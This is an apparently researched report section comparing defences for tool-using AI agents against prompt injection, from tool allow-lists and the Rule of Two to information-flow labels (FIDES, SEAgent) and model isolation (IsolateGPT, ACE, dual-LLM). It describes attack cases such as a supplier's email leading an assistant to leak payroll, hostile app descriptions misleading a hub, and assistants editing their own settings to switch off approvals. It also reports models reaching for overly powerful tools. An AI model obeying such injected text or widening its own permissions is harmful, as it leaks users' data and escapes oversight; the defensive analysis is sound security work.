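MiniScope is another system for enforcing least privilege on agents that call tools. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) groups it with Progent as a system that works mainly at the level of individual agents and their tool calls.

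#### What remains of the supplier's attack

For the reply to the supplier, an application could let `read_file` open only the file the user named and let `send_email` send only to the supplier. The table compares these limits with the coarser limits, assuming the model follows every hostile instruction in the supplier's email.

| Limit on the session | Chains left | What the supplier could still obtain |
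|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Anything the 12 tools can read |
| Fixed list without payroll | 24 | Anything except payroll |
| List for this task | 1 | Other emails and any file the user can open |
| List for this task, plus rules on the file and recipient | 1 | Other emails and anything in the named file |
| The same, with `read_email` limited to this message | 1 | Anything in the named file |

The rule on recipients would stop the model from writing to a stranger, but it gives no protection here, because the user wants to answer the supplier. The only protection comes from the limits on what the session can read, and these still allow the model to send the whole file when the user wanted to share one figure. To prevent that, the application would need a rule about the body of the email, and such rules are hard to write for free text. In the Progent example, the rule for Slack fixes the recipient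 but permits any message.

### Why the application has to enforce the list

Removing a tool's description from the context does not by itself prevent calls to it. A model can output the name of a tool whose description it has not seen, for instance because the supplier's email mentions `read_payroll` and explains its arguments. If the application runs any call with a valid name, the attack succeeds. Iyer and Suresh Babu make their guarantee conditional on the software rejecting every call to a tool outside the current list, however the model words the request.

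The list also has to be stored where the session cannot change it. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes several attacks on coding assistants that were allowed to write files without asking. The attackers used this permission to edit the assistants' settings and add more dangerous tools to the list of those they could run without approval. AgentForger exploited a similar weakness by having OpenAI's Agent Builder switch off approvals.

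OWASP also recommends that the systems behind the tools check every request against their own security policies and never rely on the model to decide what is allowed. The payroll system could then refuse a request from a session that only has permission to read mail. This works only if the session's credentials are limited to what the task needs, because an assistant with all of the user's rights would still be a confused deputy.

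#### Asking the model to use weaker tools

A developer could leave every tool available and rely on the model to choose the least powerful one that will do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when no attacker is present. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. In one illustration, a user asks about their calendar, and the model can use either a tool that reads only the calendar or broader tools that also open emails and files. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete its scenario's task.

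The researchers gave each model up to five turns and made the narrow tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors. They recorded how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried every narrow one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 55.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, but under 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

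Tool failures also made the better models more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. Most of its overall rate of almost 10 per cent therefore came from its response to errors that had nothing to do with permissions. An attacker might be able to exploit this by making a narrow tool fail, or by writing in an email that it no longer works, although the study tested neither.

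Instructions to prefer weaker tools gave only limited protection once tools started to fail. Additional training worked better. Yang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools and largely preserved the model's other abilities. The scenarios were simulated, and companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. Training also only makes unnecessary use less likely. An application could have prevented it in all 544 scenarios by withholding the three powerful tools, and the model would still have had what it needed.

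Training the model remains useful even when the application enforces a list of allowed tools, because some tasks need a powerful tool for one step and a narrow one for the rest. A list for the whole task has to include both.

### Who writes the rules, and how they age

Every method in this section depends on somebody's judgement about tools. For Risk-Aware Causal Gating, two people labelled the risk of each tool and sometimes disagreed. They differed over whether creating a draft email is low or medium risk, and over how to label a tool that changes calendar events, which is usually harmless but could move a legal deadline. They settled disagreements by choosing the higher label, since an unnecessary check does less harm than a missing one. A company with thousands of tools would have to repeat this work or leave it to a model.

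Labels on single tools also don't show the dangers that arise when several assistants' tools are combined. Suppose one assistant can read strangers' email and update customer records, while another can read those records, open the payroll and send messages. The first assistant has no payroll tool, but it can copy a hostile instruction into a record that the second will read. Parisel argues that reviewing permissions one by one will not reveal this danger. He proposes mapping which assistants can influence one another, through shared data or direct messages, and treating each assistant as if it also had the powers of every assistant it can influence. The proposal is a theory with a worked example, and he does not claim that every link on such a map would allow an attack.

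#### Connectors that change after approval

Even a correct list can become wrong when a vendor changes its product. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them (37 per cent) changed in some way.

Most of the recorded changes did not directly involve permissions. Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, changed the inputs of 664 tools and added 1,686 tools to existing connectors. The changes that most clearly increased access were less common. Connectors requested 86 new permission scopes, which define what a connector may do in a user's account. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content, and vendors reclassified 12 tools from read-only to able to write.

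The firm picked out some of the larger changes:

| Connector | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 14 tools, 1 permission scope | 32 tools, 34 permission scopes |
| Miro | 5 tools, 1 able to write | 31 tools, 15 able to write |
| Dropbox | 8 tools, 3 able to write | 24 tools, 10 able to write |
| Google Drive | 35 tools, 9 marked destructive | 47 tools, 16 marked destructive |

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it has a reason to emphasise how much they change. A change isn't necessarily dangerous, and some of the rewritten descriptions may have made tools safer. The firm says changes rarely come with a notification or a new request for consent. It does not report how many customers were using the new tools.

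Whether a new tool reaches the model depends on how the company wrote its list of approved tools. If an administrator approved the whole Slack connector, the model may go from 14 tools to 32 without anyone approving the new ones. A list that names individual tools and blocks everything else, as Progent does by default, would keep new tools out until somebody approved them.

Selecting tools by name does not help when a tool keeps its name but changes what it does. A rule that checks the `to` field of a message may miss recipients that the vendor has moved to a new field. The application could save the approved definition of each tool and suspend the tool whenever its definition changes. At the rate of change PromptArmor measured, this would require continual reviews, and users would lose access to each suspended tool until its review was finished.

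Having a model write the rules for each task avoids some of this work, because the model reads the current tool definitions every time. But a vendor can then influence the rules by rewriting a tool's description. ToolFence assumes that tool specifications are trustworthy, so a company using it would still have to decide whether to trust each new description.

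## Can access be cut once a session has read untrusted text?

A tool list chosen based on the task doesn't reflect what the session later reads. An application can also track the session's history and withdraw access that has become dangerous because of it. The office assistant could then send email freely until it opened a stranger's message, after which it would lose some or all of that ability.

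### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest rules of this kind depend on which capabilities a session combines. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who connect tools from different sources never to combine all three of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

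- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

Meta's Rule of Two has broader conditions than Willison's lethal trifecta. It adds sensitive systems to private data, and changes of state, such as deleting a file or paying a deposit, to external communication. If the supplier's email leads the office assistant to delete company files, the Rule of Two covers the case but the lethal trifecta does not, because no data leaves the company.

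Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this extension but objected that the rule treats a session that takes untrusted input and changes state as safe if it has no sensitive access. For example, an assistant that reads web pages and posts to a company's public account could publish an attacker's message. He added that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

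| What happens | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| An email leads the model to send out the payroll | Covered | Covered |
| An email leads the model to delete company files | Not covered | Covered |
| A web page leads the model to post spam, with nothing sensitive within reach | Not covered | Not covered |
| An email distorts the model's summary | Not covered | Not covered |
| The model sends salaries to the wrong Anna, with no attacker involved | Not covered | Not covered |

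Meta acknowledges that its rule does not deal with mistakes or misleading answers.

When the office assistant opens the mailbox, it is exposed to both untrusted text and private data, so the Rule of Two requires limits on what it can send or change. In Meta's example, an email assistant may write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. The assistant could instead read mail only from trustworthy senders, or work without sensitive data, but an assistant that answers suppliers could do neither.

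An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate. A hostile web page may still influence the model after the switch, but the model can no longer send out what it reads.

### Labels that follow the data

Both rules treat the session as a single unit. Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed for conventional software in the 1970s, tracks individual pieces of data. Each piece carries labels for trust and secrecy, and a result inherits the strictest labels of its inputs. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the call if it would break a rule.

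Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this method to tool-using models. Data is either trusted or untrusted, and its secrecy label can list the people allowed to read it. A result is trusted only if every input is trusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, the permitted readers of a text based on both are

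{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

In the basic version, the model's output inherits the labels of everything in the context, because the application cannot determine exactly which parts influenced the output. The whole session therefore has a label, which can only become stricter.

Costa and colleagues give two main rules. Under the trust rule, the application allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Under the secrecy rule, everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

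Suppose the user asks the office assistant to answer the supplier's email, which contains an instruction to send back a payroll figure. The user and the supplier are allowed to read the email, and the user and the payroll staff are allowed to read the payroll.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the session |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
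| `read_email` returns the message | Untrusted; user and supplier | Untrusted; user and supplier |
| `read_payroll` returns the figure | Trusted; user and payroll staff | Untrusted; user only |
| The model requests `send_email` to the supplier | Untrusted; user only | The application refuses the call |

The call breaks the trust rule because the session has read the supplier's text, and it breaks the secrecy rule because the supplier is not allowed to read the payroll. The application does not have to recognise the email as an attack, so rewording the email would not help the supplier.

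With the secrecy rule alone, the supplier could still influence what the assistant sends, but the assistant could send the data only to people entitled to it. The trust rule alone would let the assistant send the payroll to an outsider if it had read nothing untrusted, on the assumption that the user intended this. The trust rule also blocks an honest reply to the supplier, because the assistant has read the email it is answering.

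### How FIDES hides text from the model

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, avoids some of these refusals by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. If a tool result would make the session's label stricter, the application stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that name to a later tool call, and the application fills in the contents. The session stays trusted because the model has not read the text.

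FIDES can hide individual fields, so the model may see an email's date but not its body. It can also require a trusted recipient while allowing the message to contain untrusted text.

If a user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails, an isolated model with no tools reads the emails and stores the summary in a new variable. A hostile email could distort the summary, but it could not make the main model choose another tool or recipient.

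Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the hidden text. For example, a user may want a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, and the developer can let the main model act on that answer. The isolated model then extracts the meeting details into another variable for the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false calendar entry, but couldn't send the main model further instructions through a yes or no.

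With FIDES, the office assistant could send the supplier the delivery schedule without its main model reading the body of the email. The application would have to treat the sender's address as trusted and list the supplier among the schedule's permitted readers. The payroll instruction would remain in a variable.

### What FIDES prevented and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using attacks that assumed knowledge of the available tools. An ordinary assistant allowed 152 successful attacks, while AgentDojo's filter, which chooses tools based on the task, allowed 20. With its rules switched off, FIDES still hid text in variables, but it allowed 21 attacks because the main model could ask to open a variable and then follow what it read. With the rules on, no attack succeeded.

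The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing which fields attackers will use. The researchers also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, including messages that the rules allowed and attacks that only altered text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, although some still affected the output.

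The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary assistant | Labels and rules, no hidden variables | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

A 34-percentage-point loss of utility is large for an assistant, though Costa and colleagues call it modest. Hidden variables recovered only about 8 of the 42 points lost to labels and rules. In the travel environment they lowered utility further, because the rules already allowed most of the necessary calls and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables.

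Part of this loss depends on the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over a system with only labels and rules roughly doubled. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle variables better.

The rules cause the rest of the drop in performance. In about 43 per cent of the Slack tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks, the right next step depends on what a tool returns. For example, a user may ask the assistant to follow payment instructions in a file. Once the main model has read the untrusted file, the trust rule blocks the payment, however capable the model is. The tests did not include the restricted yes-or-no answers, which might have let the assistant complete some of these tasks.

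FIDES also does not track what people can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant books a meeting with the bank only when the payroll exceeds a certain sum, anyone who sees the booking learns that the payroll exceeds that sum. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which introduces a competing tracker called NeuroTaint, measured both kinds of error. FIDES missed 23 of 40 indirect flows of this sort and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 control cases, where the data had not influenced the later action. NeuroTaint missed three and raised one false alarm. The researchers designed both the test and NeuroTaint, so the comparison may favour NeuroTaint, but both weaknesses are consistent with how FIDES works.

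### Rules about the path between tools

SEAgent, the system presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. It uses mandatory access control, which enforces central rules whatever the model requests. Each tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are private or unverified.

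SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes between agents and tools as the session runs, and its rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule blocks any path from unverified outside content to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to `send_email`. The second rule would stop the office assistant from emailing the payroll figure even if the session had read nothing from outside.

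SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so an attack that the rule-writer did not anticipate can get through. Progent instead blocks any call that no rule permits.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1 per cent to zero. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks, it raised false alarms in 5.1 per cent of tasks that needed three or more tools and in none that needed one or two. Because attacks and false alarms were measured on different benchmarks, these results do not show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block. FIDES's results suggest the number could be considerable.

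There were only two false alarms on API-Bank. In both, the assistant had consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled unverified, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in practice. That would prevent the false alarms, but it would also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### When one message restricts the rest of the session

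Since labels only become stricter, a long session can end up with almost everything restricted, which is known as label creep. Three of the office assistant's 12 tools bring in outside text. If each call were equally likely to use any of the 12, the session would have a (9/12)^5, or about 24 per cent, chance of still being trusted after five calls, and about a 6 per cent chance after ten.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless developers find safe ways to relax labels (declassification). In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among several agents. Using more agents, and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, reduced the spread of secret labels but could not prevent it. The simulation used no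 language models and counted calls with strict labels rather than failed tasks, so how much label creep would hinder real agents remains uncertain.

#### Starting a fresh session

A new session has an empty context, so it has no restrictions. SEAgent clears the context and the graph after every request, because otherwise a web search in one request could block an unrelated action in the next.

Clearing the context also removes the memory a model needs to understand a request like "send her the other one as well". SEAgent therefore stores past requests and tool results, and a model selects the entries relevant to each new request. SEAgent's graph records where those entries came from, so text from an old web page is not treated as trusted when it is reused. Without that record, a hostile instruction could pass from one session to the next, as one did through ChatGPT's memory in the ZombieAgent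 attack.

This memory also comes with a loss of accuracy. When Ji and colleagues switched it on, SEAgent made correct tool calls 68.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73.0 per cent for an unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks, the figures were 50.0 and 74.4 per cent.

#### Keeping the text hidden or tracking it more precisely

Hidden variables delay label creep until the main model has to read their contents. They work well for moving a document from one place to another, but less well when the user wants the assistant to act on what the document says.

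*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing strict labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. An answer that contained almost no information from the supplier's email could then keep a nearly clean label. But the application would need a limit on acceptable influence, and changing one digit in an account number can redirect a payment.

#### Approving a single release

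A user can also approve one exception without relaxing the rules for the rest of the session. SEAgent's rules can block a call or ask the user first. The prompt shows the path the information has taken, and blocking is the default. "Allow once" applies only to the current request, while "Always allow this pattern" permanently exempts that path, which a later attack might also use.

For the office assistant, the user could approve sending the delivery schedule to the supplier while the payroll stayed restricted. This works only if the user reads the approval prompt, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading.

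Labels could make prompts less frequent and more informative. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for its developer tools, including GitHub's command-line coding assistant. Microsoft suggests asking the user only when it matters, such as when an action may reveal information to someone without access to it. The prompt could show where untrusted data came from, what the assistant would share and with whom. In the GitHub attack, such a prompt could have warned the user that private code was about to become public.

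Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT is a cruder restriction that does not depend on what the chat has read. It launched in February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said then that it was meant for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. In June, the company began offering it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers manage themselves.

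The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists these effects:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Limited to stored copies of pages |
| Images in ordinary answers | May not appear; ChatGPT cannot fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can upload files |
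| Apps on personal and self-managed business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
| Apps in workspaces run by an administrator | The administrator decides |
| Memory, uploads and sharing conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, the coding assistant | Unchanged |

Lockdown Mode mainly removes one part of the lethal trifecta, external communication. It turns off Deep Research, which closes the route that ShadowLeak used. It also limits browsing to stored pages, which should stop attacks like ZombieAgent from sending data through web addresses, because the requests do not leave OpenAI's network.

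Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data won't leak. Memory also stays on unless the user or administrator turns it off separately, so this mode alone does not prevent a hostile file from planting instructions for later chats.

In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode's protection depends heavily on the administrator, because it does not automatically disable every app that can make changes an outsider might see. OpenAI advises against allowing such changes. Miggo's attack used one to get data out of Google Calendar.

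Personal users can switch the mode off for a single chat. They have to do this if they want Deep Research to combine their email with the live web, and that chat then has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

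## Can the work be divided among models with different tools?

Labels and Lockdown Mode restrict what a single session can do. An application can instead run several models, each with its own context and tools, so that the model that reads the supplier's email cannot open the payroll. The reading model is still just as easy to deceive, but an attacker who deceives it gains only that model's tools. Developers can divide the work between apps, between reading and acting, or between documents.

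### A separate model for each app

IsolateGPT, the system by Wu and colleagues, runs each app in a "spoke", an isolated process with its own model and memory. A central "hub" receives the user's requests. The hub and the spokes each have an operator, which is ordinary code, and all messages between them pass through these operators. An operator does not interpret language, so it cannot follow instructions in hostile text.

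Suppose the user wants to email someone a report stored on a cloud drive.

1. The hub's operator passes the request to a planning model, which selects the email app and notes that it may need help from the drive app.
2. With the user's permission, the operator sends the request and any necessary personal data to the email spoke.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. It has a list of functions that the system supports, but the list does not reveal which apps the user has installed.
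4. The email spoke's operator requests the file function from the hub, which returns the required formats for the request and the answer.
5. The hub relays the formatted request to the drive spoke and brings back the answer.
6. The email app sends the message once the user has confirmed it.

One exchange between two apps can require the user's consent three times, although the user can grant permission in advance. The operators discard any message in the wrong format. Code can check some values, such as dates and whole numbers, but Wu and colleagues leave the user to check free text because they know of no reliable way to detect hostile instructions. They also suggest that code could check web addresses, but ShadowLeak showed that a valid address can carry stolen data.

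To help the user decide, the hub compares each request with its own plan and adds a warning if the plan did not include those apps working together. In the office assistant, the supplier's email could manipulate the email app's model, but that model would have to request the payroll through the hub. The user would then see a warning, because the hub's plan for answering the supplier would not include the payroll app.

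Wu and colleagues do not try to prevent attacks that stay inside one app. An email app alone has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. If the supplier's email asks for other emails from the same mailbox, the only remaining safeguard is the user's confirmation before sending. A separate model for GitHub would have had the same weakness in the attack on private code, because one server supplied all the tools.

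### IsolateGPT against a shared model

To measure the effect of isolation, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, which has the same features as their isolated system but runs all apps in a shared context. Both systems used GPT-4. They took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and added 544 that tried to steal data from the system's memory.

Of the 1,598 attacks, 20.2 per cent succeeded against VanillaGPT. In IsolateGPT, an attack could not reach another app or the hub's data without the user's permission, so the researchers counted permission prompts instead of successes. A prompt appeared in 7.6 per cent of the attacks, always with a warning. The success rate could therefore range from zero, if users refused every request, to 7.6 per cent, if they approved every one. The actual rate is unknown because the experiment did not include users.

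Isolation also prevented a leak that involved no attacker. A user gave a health app details of heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma, then asked a travel app to book a flight. VanillaGPT passed the medical details to the travel app. IsolateGPT requested permission to share personal data, and the user refused. The booking then stopped until the user entered the missing information by hand.

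The researchers compared usefulness and speed on 103 requests from LangChain's benchmarks. The last column of the table is calculated from the average times.

| Type of request | Requests | Correct final answers, both systems | VanillaGPT, seconds | IsolateGPT, seconds | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | Measured by text similarity | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 100% | 32.0 | 39.2 | 22% |
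| Several apps | 20 | 100% | 30.3 | 65.3 | 116% |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 95% | 24.7 | 49.3 | 99% |

For requests without an app, the two systems' answers were about equally close to the expected text. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the extra time was under 30 per cent for 78 of the 103 requests (75.73 per cent). But 62 of the requests used one app or none, and these gain little from isolation between apps. Requests that used several apps took about twice as long on average.

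IsolateGPT started every spoke from scratch in these tests, so a system in regular use should be faster. But the researchers approved all permissions automatically, so the results leave out the time a person would spend reading prompts. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested IsolateGPT and other defences with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ASB in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*. IsolateGPT reduced the average attack success rate from 23.69 per cent to 0.12 per cent. But it was one of the two systems that lost the most utility on AgentDojo, whereas Wu and colleagues had found no loss on LangChain's benchmarks.

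Ji and colleagues explain that redesigned systems of this kind are less able to adapt to what their tools return, which AgentDojo's tasks often require. This may also partly explain the low attack success rate, since a system that completes fewer of the user's tasks may complete fewer of the attacker's.

### Attacks on the hub

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, demonstrated three attacks on IsolateGPT. In each, a user wants to compare fares from two ride-sharing apps, one of which is malicious.

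| Where the hostile text is | What it tells the hub's model | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| App's description | Leave the competitor out of the plan | Only the malicious app's fare |
| App's answer | All fare apps are compromised and used for illegal activities | A vague error message and no fare |
| App's answer | Report a higher fare for the competitor | A false comparison |

Wu and colleagues had tested an attack much like the one in the last row, and it failed. The two papers describe the hub differently. Li and colleagues say that a model in the hub reads each app's raw answer and chooses the next step, a weakness they call "a central point of failure". Wu and colleagues say that the hub's operator is ordinary code and that a separate spoke, with no app of its own, combines the fares. Li and colleagues may have tested software that differed from the published design.

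Either version still needs a model to read the answers from both apps in one context. In Wu and colleagues' design, the operators and the user are supposed to screen those answers first. A fare sent as a number would be easy to check, but a sentence containing the fare could also contain an instruction.

To stop attacks through an app's description, Wu and colleagues rely on somebody to review descriptions before apps enter the store. But they also assume that attackers can trick users into installing apps from outside the store, where that review may not take place.

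#### ACE

Li and colleagues designed ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) to prevent all three attacks. It handles a request in three stages:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the installed apps. To summarise a document, it might write a short program that uses two imaginary apps, `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`, and specifies the type of data each accepts and returns.
2. Another model matches the imaginary apps to installed ones. It considers each pair separately, so an app's description cannot argue against a competitor. Ordinary code then checks whether the plan would send data to an app that should not receive it.
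3. The system runs each app in its own container, an isolated environment with limited permissions. It passes the results along as typed data and never places them in the context of a planning model.

None of the three attacks worked on ACE, nor did any of InjecAgent's 1,054. With the best combination of models, ACE selected the right apps and ran them without errors in 75.2 per cent of cases. When the same model did both the planning and the matching, ACE succeeded in 47.2 to 67.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

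Even with the best combination, ACE failed to match the right app in about 18 per cent of cases. This is one drawback of planning without knowing which tools exist. ACE also handles only single requests, so a user could not follow up with "send her the other one as well". A malicious app may still be able to promote itself with a description that fits exactly what the plan needs, though it can no longer exclude a competitor.

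### One model that reads and one that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. This boundary does not depend on who made the app. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

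If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

1. The privileged model requests the email and tells the controller to store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name. It does not show the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
4. The controller gives the quarantined model the text, stores its answer as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
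5. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

Hostile text in the email cannot add a tool call to this sequence, but it can still change the data in an existing call. FIDES, which extends this design, uses labels to restrict where such data may go. Without these labels, the privileged model can pass a variable to a tool such as `send_email` with no check on the variable's contents.

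*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a case that Google DeepMind researchers found. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the hostile text. The researchers designed CaMeL to check where such values come from before a tool uses them.

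Giving the quarantined model private data creates a similar problem. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an assistant reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends that reply to the attacker. An instruction in the email could get the model to copy the notes into the reply without changing the planned sequence of calls. To avoid this, the office assistant should give the model that drafts the reply only what the supplier may see.

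Willison himself called the design "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and one programming mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text can make the separation useless. The quarantined model's answer can also deceive the user. For example, it might present private data as a meaningless code and tell the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture.

### One model for each document

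Map-reduce splits a large computation into many small, independent ones and then combines the results. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to untrusted documents and describes it as a special case of the dual LLM design.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, an instruction in any of them could lead it to open other files and email their contents to an attacker. With map-reduce, the work proceeds as follows:

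1. The application starts a separate model for each file. None of these models has harmful tools or sees the other files.
2. Each model answers whether its file contains an invoice, with only yes or no allowed.
3. The application collects the files that received a yes.
4. Another model writes the email and sends it to the accounting department.

An attacker can then use a hostile file only to get it accepted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a fake invoice.

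This protection depends on how the application handles the last step. If the model that sends the email also reads the selected invoices, a hostile file among them can still manipulate it. File names can be dangerous too, because an attacker may be able to choose them. A safer application would show the final model only a number for each file and use ordinary code to attach the files.

*Design Patterns* also allows ordinary code, instead of a model, to combine the answers with a method that one false answer cannot easily upset. RobustRAG, which *From Models to Services* (2026) summarises, has a model answer a question separately from each retrieved passage, then combines the answers. Hostile passages provably cannot change the result unless there are more than a certain number of them, so the guarantee is most useful when it is difficult for an attacker to add passages.

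### What may cross between the models

All three divisions work only if a model that has read untrusted text cannot pass instructions to a model with more authority. Passing a variable name meets this condition because the privileged model never sees the variable's contents. If the privileged model needs to learn something from the text, the application has to restrict the form of the answer.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to cross the boundary between models, but not free text. An answer may contain several values, but they limit the length of lists so that an attacker cannot spell out a message through a long series of harmless-looking values.

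The table applies this condition to the office assistant.

| Answer that crosses | What a hostile email can choose | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: "Does this email ask for a meeting?" | One of two answers | An unwanted meeting |
| Whole number from 0 to 10: "How urgent is it?" | One of 11 answers | The email moves to the top of the list |
| Account number in a valid format | Any account | The assistant pays the attacker |
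| Free text: "Summarise the email" | Any wording | The summary carries an instruction to the model with the tools |

Checking a number's format prevents it from carrying an instruction, but the number can still be false. Jacob and colleagues do not aim to stop attacks that use misleading values. A yes-or-no answer can also cause serious harm if it triggers a consequential action, such as paying an invoice whenever the answer is yes.

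*L3M* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the attacker's remaining influence. In its example, an assistant sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A separate model with no access to the project or the network reads each report and returns one of three permitted words. Each answer gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, provided that delays and failures reveal nothing more. Over five answers, the attacker can choose among at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The developer still has to make sure that none of them leads to an unacceptable action.

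#### Three assistants that pass only restricted answers

Jacob and colleagues built three assistants for tasks in which the privileged model needs information from untrusted text. In their shopping assistant, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives the number of reviews and the median of each score. One hostile review among many can have little effect on the medians, but somebody who writes more than half of the reviews controls them.

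The second assistant arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model selects the other person's preferred times from a fixed list of slots, and the privileged model compares them with the user's private calendar. A separate model writes the reply without seeing the incoming email. The meeting's description stays in a variable until the assistant adds it to the calendar.

To fix a bug, the quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category, file numbers and line numbers. A planning model examines a clean copy of the code and uses these details to propose three repair plans in plain language. A judge that has read the bug report compares the plans but is allowed to return only the number of the one it prefers. The privileged model then receives the chosen plan and makes the repair.

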